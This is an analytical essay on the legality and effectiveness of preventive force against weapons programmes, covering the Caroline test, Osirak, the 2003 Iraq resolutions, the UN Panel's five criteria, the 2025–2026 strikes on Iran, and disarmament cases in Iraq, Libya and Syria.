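One legal basis for using force is authorisation by the Security Council under Article 42 of the UN Charter. Article 39 lets the Council act on a mere threat to the peace, so it could lawfully approve a preventive strike on a weapons programme. The Charter's drafters expected members to put troops at the Council's disposal, but no member ever has. The Council instead authorises willing states to use "all necessary means", as it did after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990.

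The other exception is self-defence. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. The state must immediately report its actions to the Council. Customary law also requires the force to be necessary, meaning that peaceful alternatives have failed or would be useless, and proportionate, meaning no greater than the defence needs.

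### The Caroline test

Read literally, Article 51 of the UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defense only after an armed attack has occurred. Many governments, including the US government, hold that an older rule of customary international law still lets a state strike first when an attack is imminent.

The rule goes back to a British raid in December 1837. Rebels against British rule in Canada had occupied an island in the Niagara River, and an American steamer, the Caroline, was carrying supplies to them. British forces crossed to the American shore, seized the ship and set it on fire. At least one American died. Britain claimed self-defence. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, replied in 1841 that Britain would have to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that its forces had done nothing unreasonable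 or excessive. The British envoy accepted this standard the next year but insisted that the raid had met it. The two governments then let the matter rest.

The Caroline incident is an awkward precedent for striking first because international law did not yet forbid war in 1837 and the rebels had already been firing at the Canadian shore. Lawyers still use Webster's words to distinguish pre-emptive force, against an attack believed to be imminent, from preventive force, against a danger that may develop later. The usual example of pre-emption is Israel's strike on the Egyptian air force in June 1967. Egypt had massed troops near the border, expelled UN peacekeepers and closed a strait to Israeli ships, although historians dispute whether it meant to attack. Bombing an unfinished weapons plant is preventive, and on the prevailing view it is unlawful without the UN Security Council's approval.

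After the attacks of September 2001, the US government wanted a looser rule. President Bush's 2002 National Security Strategy called for "preemptive" action even when the time and place of the enemy's attack were uncertain, action that most lawyers would call preventive. Michael Schmitt, an American law professor and former air force lawyer, proposed a standard between the two in 2003. As he explains in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025), a state may strike first if its enemy is irrevocably committed to attacking, the enemy is able to attack, and this is the last opportunity for an effective defence. The attack may still be some way off. However, the state that wants to strike judges all three conditions itself, usually from intelligence that nobody else can check.

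### Osirak and Resolution 487

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor at Tuwaitha that was due to come under regular IAEA inspection. Israel claimed self-defence, arguing that the reactor would soon start up and that bombing it afterwards would spread radioactive material over Baghdad. This was a last-opportunity argument, but only about when the reactor could be bombed safely. Iraq had no bomb, and Israel had no evidence that Iraq had decided to attack.

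*Security Council resolution 487* (1981), adopted by 15 votes to none, with the United States voting for it, condemned Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter. It also recognized Iraq's right to redress and called on Israel to put its own nuclear facilities under safeguards. The resolution imposed no penalty, and Israel neither provided redress nor accepted the safeguards.

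In Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (2026), Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, cites the American position on Israel's raid on Osirak, which was that the capacity to destroy another state was not enough to justify defensive force. But the American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, told the UN Security Council that her government's judgement rested solely on Israel's failure to exhaust peaceful means. That left open whether a raid would have been lawful once diplomacy had failed.

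The UN Security Council did not condemn Israel's 2007 strike on the Syrian reactor. Its silence is weak evidence of approval, since Syria denied having a reactor.

### Resolution 1441 and the second vote

Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, governments argued about whether the Council had already authorised it. The dispute turned on three resolutions:

- Resolution 678 of November 1990 authorised "all necessary means" to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and restore peace in the area.
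- Resolution 687 of April 1991 set the terms of the ceasefire, under which Iraq had to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes.
- Resolution 1441 of November 2002, adopted unanimously, declared Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations and gave it a final opportunity to comply. False declarations combined with a failure to cooperate would be a further material breach. The Council would then meet to "consider the situation", and it reminded Iraq of its repeated warnings of "serious consequences".

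The United States and Britain argued that the ceasefire had only suspended the authority to use force, and that a material breach revived it. Resolution 1441 had already established one breach and defined what would count as a further one. It required the Council to meet and "consider" the matter, and American negotiators had kept out wording that would have required another decision.

France, Russia and China replied that only the Council could end its own ceasefire. They also noted that "serious consequences" was not the phrase the Council used to authorise war. When the resolution passed, the American ambassador, John Negroponte, had assured the Council that it contained no "hidden triggers" and no "automaticity" about the use of force. But he added that it did not stop any state from enforcing UN resolutions. The resolution had passed unanimously partly because each side could read the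 wording in its own way.

In February 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain proposed a second resolution on Iraq. They gave up on 17 March, when they still lacked nine certain votes and faced a French veto. Britain's attorney general, Peter Goldsmith, had advised the prime minister on 7 March that a second resolution was the safest course, but that a reasonable case could be made for going to war without one. He then said publicly, without qualification, that the war was lawful. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, the Foreign Office's deputy legal adviser, disagreed and resigned. The invasion began on 20 March, and investigators later found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

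The legal case against the 2003 Iraq war seems stronger. If any member of the 1990 coalition could revive Resolution 678 by alleging a breach, the Council would have permanently given up control over its authorisation of force. Drafters of a future resolution could avoid this dispute by stating whether force requires another vote, but an explicit answer might have prevented Resolution 1441 from passing unanimously.

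### Five criteria for legitimate force

In September 2003, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan warned that a right to use force without the Security Council's agreement would threaten the principles on which peace had rested since 1945. He set up a High-level Panel of 16 former officials and diplomats to propose reforms. One member, former Australian foreign minister Gareth Evans, objects in *When is it right to fight* that a state attacking without the Council's agreement would in effect be the sole judge of whether the threat was real.

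The UN Panel's report, *A more secure world* (2004), accepted pre-emptive self-defence against an imminent attack. It said that a government worried about a more distant threat should take its evidence to the Security Council, which could authorise preventive force. If the Council refused, there would be time to try persuasion, deterrence and containment before returning to the military option. The United States had hoped for a wider right of self-defence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Addresses Global Security Issues*. The Panel rejected this because allowing one state to act alone would mean allowing every state to do so.

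The report then named five tests that the Council should apply before it approves any use of force:

1. Seriousness of threat: is the threatened harm clear and serious enough to justify force?
2. Proper purpose: is the main aim to stop that threat, whatever other motives there may be?
3. Last resort: has every non-military option been explored, with good reason to think that none will work?
4. Proportional means: are the scale, duration and intensity the minimum needed?
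5. Balance of consequences: is there a reasonable chance of success, and is acting unlikely to do more harm than not acting?

The tests closely resemble those of the just war tradition in Christian ethics. The Panel drew on *The Responsibility to Protect*, a 2001 report by an international commission (The Japan Times, 2005). That commission was mainly concerned with massacres inside a state, which outsiders can often see. A hidden weapons programme is harder to assess, so the same criteria are easier to misapply.

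A critique published by the Hoover Institution, an American research institute, argues that the Panel treated disagreements of substance as problems of language and ignored the incentives that states respond to. This is partly right. A government determined to fight can give a suitable answer on each of the five criteria, and the criteria do not cover what happens if the Council refuses to act on a strong case. They would still have been useful in public debate, because a government that had to address each one separately would find it harder to use a strong answer on the seriousness of the threat to distract from a weak one on last resort. Annan asked the Council to adopt them, but world leaders left them out of their agreement at the UN summit in September 2005.

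### A duty to prevent

The American foreign policy scholars Lee Feinstein and Anne-Marie Slaughter argued in "A Duty to Prevent" (Foreign Affairs, early 2004) that states have a collective duty to stop certain governments from acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The duty would apply to governments whose rulers face no internal checks on their power. The Non-Proliferation Treaty treats a closed dictatorship and an open democracy alike, though the dictatorship can hide a programme more easily and has no opposition to restrain it.

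Most of the proposed measures, such as early diplomatic pressure, inspections and interception of shipments, fall short of force. Under the proposal, force would be a last resort, used on the smallest scale that would work and only if it was unlikely to make matters worse. The Security Council should decide whether to use it. If a veto blocked the Council, the regional organisation most affected should act, and after that another broad organisation such as NATO. A coalition or a single state could act only after these options had been tried in good faith.

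Critics object that powerful states would apply the duty selectively. Pakistan, Abdul Qadeer Khan's home country, closely fitted the description because it had nuclear weapons and a military ruler. But it was helping the United States in Afghanistan, and Washington made it a major non-NATO ally in June 2004.

Intelligence may also miss a weapons programme or report one that does not exist. Western agencies missed Iraq's calutrons before 1991, and in October 2002 American agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. An early strike rests on less evidence than a late one, because a programme in its first stages leaves fewer traces.

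Governments with other aims can also use a duty to prevent as a pretext for force. Days before invading Ukraine in February 2022, President Putin claimed that the country intended to build nuclear weapons, and he cited Article 51 when the invasion began.

Feinstein and Slaughter partly answer this by insisting on a collective decision, since Russia could not have won a vote for its invasion in any broad organisation. But a collective decision is least likely when the suspect has a powerful friend, and their last step then lets the state that wants to attack judge the case itself. A rule that singles out a type of government also gives every government of that type a reason to get its weapons before other states agree to act.

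### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites there on 21 June. Just Security, an online law journal based at New York University, has collected more than 60 articles on these strikes and the war that followed in 2026.

Marko Milanovic, a professor of international law, wrote within hours of Israel's operation that it was almost certainly illegal, according to another Just Security article. Schmitt thought a plausible case could be made either way. The strike was unlawful under the traditional test because no Iranian nuclear attack was imminent, but its legality under Schmitt's own test depended on how generously one read each condition.

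| Schmitt's condition | In Israel's favour | Against Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to attack | Iran's leaders had called for Israel's destruction for decades | The threats may have been for audiences at home |
| Capability | Iran was close to a bomb and could have assembled one in secret | It had no bomb, and in March US intelligence had judged that it was not building one |
| Last opportunity | A finished bomb could go deep underground; Israel thought talks were futile | American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet on 15 June |

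On the first condition, Schmitt argues that the side making threats should bear the risk that others believe them, especially when a mistake could destroy a country. This is reasonable up to a point, but many hostile governments threaten each other, and the rule would treat a speech as evidence of an irrevocable decision. Federica D'Alessandra, who co-chairs a forum on the rule of law at the International Bar Association, places the burden of showing that the threat is imminent on the attacker (the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*).

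Israel's official legal paper, reprinted in JUSTICE, a journal of Jewish lawyers, argues that the strike met even the strict conditions of necessity and proportionality. But it mainly argues that Israel did not have to meet them again, because it was already at war with Iran. The two countries had exchanged direct attacks in 2024, and Iran supported armed groups that were fighting Israel. Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, two Israeli law professors, found that the nuclear threat was not imminent but accepted a version of the argument about the wider war. Schmitt agreed that a conflict existed but thought that attacking nuclear sites after a lull was a big enough change to need its own justification.

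The IAEA's finding of non-compliance the day before the attack added to the evidence against Iran, but it gave nobody a right to strike.

### The war of 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The fullest American justification came almost two months later in *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), by the U.S. State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein. He argues that the attack was the latest round of a conflict that had lasted for years, and at the very least since June 2025, and that the ceasefire that month had only paused it. In his view, the United States was defending itself as well as Israel, which had requested its help, and did not need to show again that an attack was imminent or that force was necessary.

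Rubinstein explicitly does not rely on imminence. But he adds that the last effective chance to stop a nuclear attack may come before the enemy has a weapon, and that it is unreasonable to require a state to wait until a missile is ready.

Finucane replies that this confuses the rules on starting a war with the rules on fighting one. An armed conflict can legally exist after the capture of a single soldier, so its existence does not show who had a right to attack. Russia had been fighting in Ukraine since 2014, but its invasion in 2022 was still illegal. President Trump had himself declared an "Official END" to the June war. The memorandum named no Iranian attack on Israel or the United States since then. Omani mediators said talks were due to continue the following week.

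More than 100 American experts reached the same conclusion in a letter, *Over 100 International Law Experts Warn* (Just Security, 2026). Even Schmitt, who had thought a justification arguable in 2025, saw no similar one when he wrote with two colleagues before the attack. By American and Israeli accounts, the earlier strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme, which made the threat less urgent.

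Kenneth Watkin, once the Canadian forces' top lawyer, defends the view that the conflict with Iran never ended. In Just Security's *Operation Epic Fury*, he argues that lawyers who examine each attack separately miss a long campaign by Iran and the groups it arms. But he thinks necessity and proportionality apply throughout a conflict, and he is unsure that the American war aims met them. Removing a nuclear threat would be easier to justify than overthrowing a government, but Trump had said in 2025 that Iran's nuclear programme was already obliterated.

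The American theory would apply well beyond Iran. India and Pakistan exchanged strikes in May 2025 and stopped under a ceasefire. If an unsettled conflict is enough to justify force, either country could resume the war whenever it chose. The theory also makes Iran's breaches of its nuclear commitments almost irrelevant to the legal case, since the right to attack would come from the earlier fighting.

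Governments were less critical of the attack than lawyers were. Canada and Australia supported it within hours, although Canada's prime minister later called it inconsistent with international law. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said it was "not the time to lecture our partners and allies". Spain and Italy called the attack illegal, and China and Russia condemned it. On 11 March the Security Council voted 13 to none to condemn Iran's strikes on its Arab neighbours, without mentioning the American and Israeli strikes. The United States could have vetoed any criticism of itself, so the vote is weak evidence that the war was legal, although an opinion article by JNS (2026), a Jewish news agency, counts it in favour.

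In *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (Just Security, 2026), Shany and Cohen explore two other explanations for the mild reactions. Governments may have regarded the war as illegal but legitimate, as many regarded NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999. Or they may accept that a state facing destruction will protect itself whatever the law says, particularly when the Council has failed to act. Shany and Cohen see a danger that each leader would then decide what is legitimate. Tom Dannenbaum and Rebecca Hamilton reject both ideas in *Aggression, Plain and Simple*, also in Just Security. They think that allies kept quiet because those governments feared Trump or liked the likely result, so their silence does not show that states want different rules.

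### The five criteria in an uncertain case

Suppose a country has expelled its inspectors and is digging a tunnel. A neighbour's intelligence service estimates a 60 percent chance that the tunnel holds a secret enrichment plant. If it does, a bomb could be ready in four months. In two weeks the tunnel will be too deep to bomb. The neighbour proposes a single air raid, with a 50 percent chance of destroying the plant.

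On the prevailing view, the raid would be unlawful without the Security Council's approval, even if it were certain that the plant existed, because no attack is imminent. If the neighbour takes the case to the Council, its members could apply the Panel's criteria as follows.

| Criterion | Facts | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness of threat | A possible bomb in hostile hands | Arguably, though the threat is far from clear |
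| Proper purpose | The tunnel is the only target | Yes |
| Last resort | The country refused a final offer of inspections; sanctions would take nine months | Yes |
| Proportional means | One raid on one site | Yes |
| Balance of consequences | Depends on the odds and the costs | No, on the figures below |

Let p be the chance that the plant exists, s the chance that the raid destroys it, H the harm avoided if it does, and C the cost of the raid. C includes deaths, retaliation and the risk that the raid persuades a hesitant government to build a bomb. For simplicity, it is the same whether or not the plant exists. The raid does more good than harm on average only if

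p × s × H > C

With H = 100 and C = 40, the left side is 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 30, which is less than 40, so the raid fails the test. It would pass only if p exceeded 0.8. The balance of consequences therefore decides this case, and that balance depends on the quality of the intelligence. If there had been a year left before the tunnel was out of reach, the last-resort criterion would have ruled out the raid for now, because there would still have been time to press for inspections.

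The result depends heavily on H. A government that fears for its country's survival might set H at 1,000, and the raid would then pass at any p above 0.08, so a rumour could justify a war. The Panel's requirement that a threat be clear as well as serious should prevent this, but the Panel did not say how clear, and the neighbour asking for permission also supplies the estimate.

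## What strikes, sabotage and imposed disarmament have achieved

Destroying a weapons plant may only delay the weapon, because the government can rebuild and may want the weapon more after the attack. How much a strike achieves depends on how long the delay lasts and what the government does in the meantime.

### Osirak and the Syrian reactor

Israel's 1981 raid destroyed Osirak before the reactor started up. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) draws on Iraqi sources that became available after the 2003 invasion and finds that the raid set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Saddam Hussein released a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention to run it. The programme turned to enriching uranium, which was slower and harder than extracting plutonium from a reactor but did not depend on a large foreign-built plant. Despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was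 close to being able to build a bomb ten years later.

Osirak was also less of a threat than it looked. Iraq's interest in nuclear weapons before the raid was inconsistent, and the reactor was poorly designed for making plutonium, according to The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*. France supplied the reactor's fuel and would probably have stopped if it had caught Iraq making plutonium illegally.

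Defenders of the raid reply that without it Iraq might have had plutonium for a bomb by the time it invaded Kuwait. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the Gulf War, later thanked the Israeli air force commander who planned the raid, saying it had made his own job easier. Defenders can also point out that the inspectors who were supposed to watch Osirak missed the enrichment work in other buildings on the same site.

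Both sides may be partly right. The raid closed one route to a bomb and made Iraq more determined to find another. But the new programme ended only because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed, which Israel could not have foreseen in 1981.

Israel's 2007 raid on the Syrian reactor at Deir ez-Zor had better results. Syria cleared the ruins, did not retaliate and is not known to have tried again. It had relied on North Korean help and had few nuclear scientists of its own. Israel did not publicly acknowledge the raid for more than ten years, which let Bashar al-Assad pretend that nothing important had happened. The civil war that began in 2011 then gave his government more urgent problems, so nobody can say how much of the lasting effect was due to the raid.

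### Stuxnet

Sabotage can delay a programme without an open attack. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Most experts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel. Outside analysts estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges. American officials privately claimed a delay of 18 months to two years, but Iran's total output of enriched uranium kept rising, so the actual delay was probably shorter.

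The IAEA's inspectors kept their access to Natanz throughout. Outsiders know about the damage mainly because the inspectors regularly counted the centrifuges.

### Which programmes get attacked, and whether it works

In "Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace" (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied when states attack nuclear programmes, using data from 1941 to 2000. Because attacks are rare, they also counted cases in which a government seriously considered one, as the United States did with China in the early 1960s. They then tested statistically in which pairs of states one was most likely to attack the other's programme or seriously consider doing so.

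An attack was more likely if the two states had fought each other before, the state with the nuclear programme was highly autocratic, or their foreign policies diverged widely. Fuhrmann and Kreps concluded that governments will accept serious consequences if they find the prospect of a particular country getting the bomb threatening enough. *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann's later survey of such cases, examines when pursuing nuclear weapons invites an attack.

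This pattern makes it difficult to measure what attacks achieve. A state with a violent history and powerful enemies is more likely to be bombed, and also has more reason to want nuclear weapons. If it speeds up its programme after a raid, it might have done so anyway. Attackers also tend to choose targets they think they can destroy, so past raids may make force look more effective than it would be against a well-protected programme.

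In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) examined whether the known attacks on nuclear facilities, from the Second World War to the raid on Syria, had each delayed the target's progress towards a bomb. Some had, but the record gave little assurance that an attack on an advanced programme such as Iran's would do the same.

The Belfer Center's short policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* likewise concludes that carefully aimed strikes may halt a programme temporarily. A state with advanced nuclear skills may respond by intensifying its work and moving it underground, while the attacker wrongly believes that the problem is solved. Because the cases are few and differ from one another, these findings are best read as warnings rather than general rules.

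### The damage in Iran

Iran is the most important test because it had the skills, the equipment and a large stock of enriched uranium when Israel and the United States attacked in June 2025. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Iran International reports an outside estimate that Iran had about 22,000 centrifuges installed before the attacks.

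Officials disagreed widely about how long the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program. American intelligence initially estimated a delay of a few months (PBS, *New U.S. intelligence report suggests Iran's nuclear program only set back*), while the Pentagon estimated up to two years (Military Times, *US strikes set back Iran's nuclear program up to 2 years*, 2025). The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* includes estimates from Israel and from the IAEA's Rafael Grossi. The latest American intelligence estimate reportedly indicates limited new damage (Miami Herald, *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*).

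| Who | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, June 2025 | A few months | Delay to the programme |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission, June 2025 | "Many years" | Delay in the ability to build weapons |
| Grossi, June 2025 | A matter of months | Time until Iran could enrich uranium again |
| Pentagon, July 2025 | One to two years, probably nearer two | Delay to the programme |
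| US intelligence, reported in May 2026 | 9–12 months, up from 3–6 before the strikes | Time to build a bomb |

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Iran might need years to rebuild its large plants but only months to enrich a small amount of uranium in a hidden one. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* adds that the delay depends on whether Iran can still reach its uranium and whether underground equipment survived, which outsiders could not confirm. Political interests also affected the estimates. President Trump had declared the programme "obliterated" and rejected the early intelligence assessment.

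According to the intelligence figures, the strikes added between three and nine months to the time Iran would need to build a bomb. By the Obama administration's account, the 2015 deal had added about nine months to the time needed to produce the uranium alone, with inspectors watching for a breach. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the newer one includes building the weapon, but it is hard to argue from them that bombing gained much more time than the deal had.

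The war that began on 28 February 2026 seems to have barely changed how long Iran would need to build a bomb. After two months of war, American intelligence still estimated 9 to 12 months, the Miami Herald reports. American forces had mostly attacked conventional targets, and the large nuclear plants were already in ruins. Israel did hit some nuclear targets. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) lists damage to entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy water plant at Khondab. Another attack damaged a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr power reactor.

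The delay could be longer than the intelligence suggests. Israel killed many of Iran's leading nuclear scientists, and David Albright, a former inspector, told Reuters that this makes it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, has argued that weaker air defences would make it easier to bomb Iran again if it rushed for a weapon. In October 2026 Grossi said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the bombed sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. However, a government that fears another attack would be unwise to rebuild in the same places.

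### Losing track of the uranium

The attacks also ended most of the monitoring. Before June 2025, the IAEA inspected Iranian sites almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency stopped inspections when the bombing began and withdrew its inspectors for their safety. In July, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

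By November 2025, the inspectors had returned to some of the 13 facilities that the bombs had missed, but to none of the seven bombed ones that had held nuclear material, according to Ynet's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock is 'long overdue', IAEA report says*. By late February, Iran had let them into every unaffected facility at least once except a power plant under construction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). The next day the new war stopped inspections again, and Iran has since opened only Bushehr to inspectors.

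Some gaps in the inspectors' knowledge predate the attacks. The IAEA lost track of Iran's centrifuge production when Iran removed cameras and other equipment in June 2022, so nobody outside Iran can say how many spare centrifuges it has (IAEA, 2025). But until June 2025 the inspectors knew where the uranium was, and they had checked 432.9 kg of the estimated 440.9 kg enriched to 60 percent.

About half of that material was probably in tunnels at Isfahan, where satellite images in early 2026 showed regular traffic near the entrance. Iran had told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan shortly before the war. Inspectors cancelled their first visit to the plant when the attacks began, and the IAEA still does not know its precise location.

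On 17 June 2026 Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum that left the question of what to do with the uranium to a final agreement. One option was to dilute it in Iran under IAEA supervision. Within a week Vice President JD Vance announced that inspectors would return, but Iran denied any plan to let them into the bombed sites, according to Naharnet's *Iran says UN watchdog will not be allowed to inspect bombed nuclear* (2026). On 8 July Trump declared the memorandum dead.

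In its latest report, dated 13 November 2026, the IAEA repeats that it cannot rule out that declared material has been diverted. The Business Times adds that the whereabouts of 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium are also unknown. The Iranian news site Tabnak, which published a Persian text of the report, correctly points out that this does not prove that Iran has diverted anything.

In terms of the breakout condition, the strikes lengthened the time Iran would need to build a bomb and probably also the time others would need to notice. To use invented numbers, suppose a bomb once took four months and inspectors would have raised the alarm after one, leaving three months to respond. If a bomb now takes ten months but intelligence agencies need eight to find the work, only two months are left. Intelligence on Iran has often been good, but Israel and the United States now rely on it to detect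 weapons work that inspectors used to look for.

### Disarming Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council tried to disarm a defeated Iraq through inspections. Under Resolution 687, a UN commission was responsible for Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and the IAEA was responsible for its nuclear programme.

The inspectors achieved more than the bombing had. When the air campaign began, the American target list had two nuclear sites, but inspectors later identified more than twenty. By 1998 the UN commission had supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles and 690 tonnes of chemical agents. The commission demolished Iraq's main germ factory in 1996, a year after Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons.

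But Iraq had made it very hard to prove that it had disarmed. In 1991 it secretly destroyed many weapons instead of handing them over, and it kept poor records, so inspectors could not tell whether a missing shell had been hidden or destroyed. Saddam also had some interest in leaving the doubt unresolved, because he feared that Iran would take advantage of a disarmed Iraq.

In October 1998 President Clinton signed a law that made it American policy to support Saddam's removal. In December, after a report that Iraq was obstructing inspections, the inspectors left, and American and British aircraft attacked for four days. American commanders estimated that the attack had set back Iraq's missile programme by at least a year, but Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons left to destroy. The attack also helped to end inspections for almost four years, during which American analysts tended to assume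 the worst about what they could not see.

The threat of invasion got inspectors back into Iraq in November 2002. They found no active weapons programme, and the United States invaded four months later.

### Libya's bargain

Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States. During the talks, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya from Abdul Qadeer Khan's network. In January 2004 an American aircraft took the most sensitive nuclear equipment to Tennessee. Libya also crushed more than 3,000 empty chemical bombs and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard gas. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations two years later.

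American officials credited the invasion of Iraq with persuading Libya to renounce its nuclear programme, and the invasion probably did frighten Muammar Gaddafi. However, he had been trying to get sanctions lifted since the 1990s, and the programme had been expensive and produced little. Libya had bought many centrifuge parts but had never run a working enrichment plant, so the programme was easier to give up than a finished bomb would have been.

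In March 2011, during an uprising against Gaddafi, the Security Council authorised force to protect Libyan civilians. NATO's bombing helped the rebels win, and they killed Gaddafi in October. The new government then found chemical weapons he had never declared.

Within days of the first air strikes on Libya in 2011, North Korea's foreign ministry called the 2003 bargain a trick to disarm the country before invading it. When John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, proposed the "Libya model" for North Korea in 2018, North Korea threatened to cancel a planned summit. Western governments had not planned in 2003 to overthrow Gaddafi, and his half-finished nuclear programme might not have saved him, but neither point would do much to reassure a leader considering the same bargain.

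### Syria's chemical stockpile

Syria's chemical disarmament began with a threat of US air strikes that did not take place. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a group of suburbs near Damascus, and President Obama prepared to bomb Syrian government forces. Russia then proposed that Syria hand over its chemical weapons. The Security Council endorsed the plan in Resolution 2118 that September, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

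Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The last of them left the country in June 2014, in the middle of a civil war, and an American ship neutralised the most dangerous ones at sea. Air strikes could not have done this safely, because bombing a depot of nerve agents may spread some of them over people nearby.

Syria's declaration was incomplete, as the later sarin attacks and the bombs found after Assad's fall confirm. Chlorine attacks began before the last declared chemicals had left the country. In Resolution 2118, the Security Council had promised measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter for any violation, but imposing them required another vote, which Russia could veto.

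The United States eventually used force, firing 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base in April 2017 after the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun. A year later, after the chlorine attack on Douma, it struck three other sites with Britain and France. No confirmed sarin attack followed the first strike, but chlorine attacks continued until at least 2018. By the second round of strikes, the Syrian government was winning the war and had less need for gas.

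Even so, the 2013 agreement was worth having because it removed most of a large arsenal that Assad, or anyone who captured a depot, could have used during eleven more years of war. It did not guarantee that Syria had no chemical weapons left, because the inspectors depended on a declaration by a government that was still fighting to survive.

### The assurance problem

A threat works only if the target expects to be safer after giving in. Thomas Schelling, an American economist and strategist, explained in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that "one more step and I shoot" must come with a promise not to shoot if the other person stops. Threats against weapons programmes often lack such a promise.

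The problem can be written as a simple inequality. Let b be the chance that a leader expects to be attacked if he keeps the forbidden programme, and a the chance if he gives it up. L is what an attack would cost him, R the reward for complying, such as an end to sanctions, and W what the programme is worth to him. He does better by complying when

(b − a)L + R > W

If L = 100, R = 10 and W = 30, a leader who thinks disarming would reduce the chance of an attack from 50 to 10 percent will comply, because 40 + 10 is more than 30. If he thinks the chance would fall only to 40 percent, he will refuse, because 10 + 10 is less than 30. Sending more bombers to the region does not help if it raises the chance of an attack equally whether or not he disarms. From 1998 Saddam had good reason to think that disarming would make little difference to the chance of an attack, since American law called for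 his removal either way.

Inspections can reassure a rival, but Coe and Vaynman argue that the information they reveal may also help it to attack. Iran's uranium is an extreme example. An honest declaration would tell the IAEA where the material is, and the Miami Herald reports that American officials considered ground raids to seize it from Isfahan. The United States has also offered $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear work, and Iran says the reward could turn inspectors into spies. Grossi has promised to protect confidential information, according to The Business Times, but he cannot guarantee that nobody will attack.

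The timing of the attacks has added to Iranian suspicion of the IAEA. Israel attacked the day after the agency's finding in June 2025, and the 2026 war began the day after another critical report. The timing does not show that inspectors helped plan either attack. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, now says the IAEA cannot demand inspections while it refuses to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Grossi said in June 2025 that nuclear facilities must never be attacked, but this was a general statement.

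A guilty government could make the same complaints. Murphy reports a joint statement in which the Western powers quote Grossi as saying that no technical obstacle keeps inspectors out of the bombed sites. Iran therefore has to base its case on the danger of another attack, but it would also benefit from secrecy if it were moving uranium to a hidden plant.

Grossi proposes to rebuild access in small steps, which he hopes would create enough confidence for a wider agreement (Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). Small steps limit what each side loses if the other breaks its word. Iran could first open an undamaged research reactor, for instance, in return for a pause in American threats. The uranium is harder to divide into steps, because Iran cannot take back information about its location if an American president withdraws a promise not to attack.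 The June memorandum lasted only three weeks.

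## Withdrawal and expiry

A government that objects to inspections can leave the treaty instead of obstructing the inspectors. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a party can lawfully buy reactors, train scientists and build an enrichment plant, as long as it accepts safeguards. It can then give three months' notice and leave, keeping what it has learned and built. After it leaves, making a bomb no longer breaks the treaty, so the IAEA's Board has no violation to find.

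The notice gives other states a clear warning, but three months may not be enough. In the earlier breakout example, sanctions took 14 months to hurt, including the five months the treaty body needed to agree. Suppose a state obeys the rules during its notice period and can build a bomb four months after leaving. Other states then have seven months, which is enough for an air strike but not for sanctions. If the notice period were a year, they would have 16 months.

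### The usual clause

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party withdraw if it "decides" that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must notify all other parties and the Security Council, and describe the events. Most arms treaties have a similar clause.

| Agreement | Notice | Condition for leaving |
|---|---|---|
| NPT | 3 months | Extraordinary events |
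| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | Extraordinary events |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | Extraordinary events |
| INF Treaty | 6 months | Extraordinary events |
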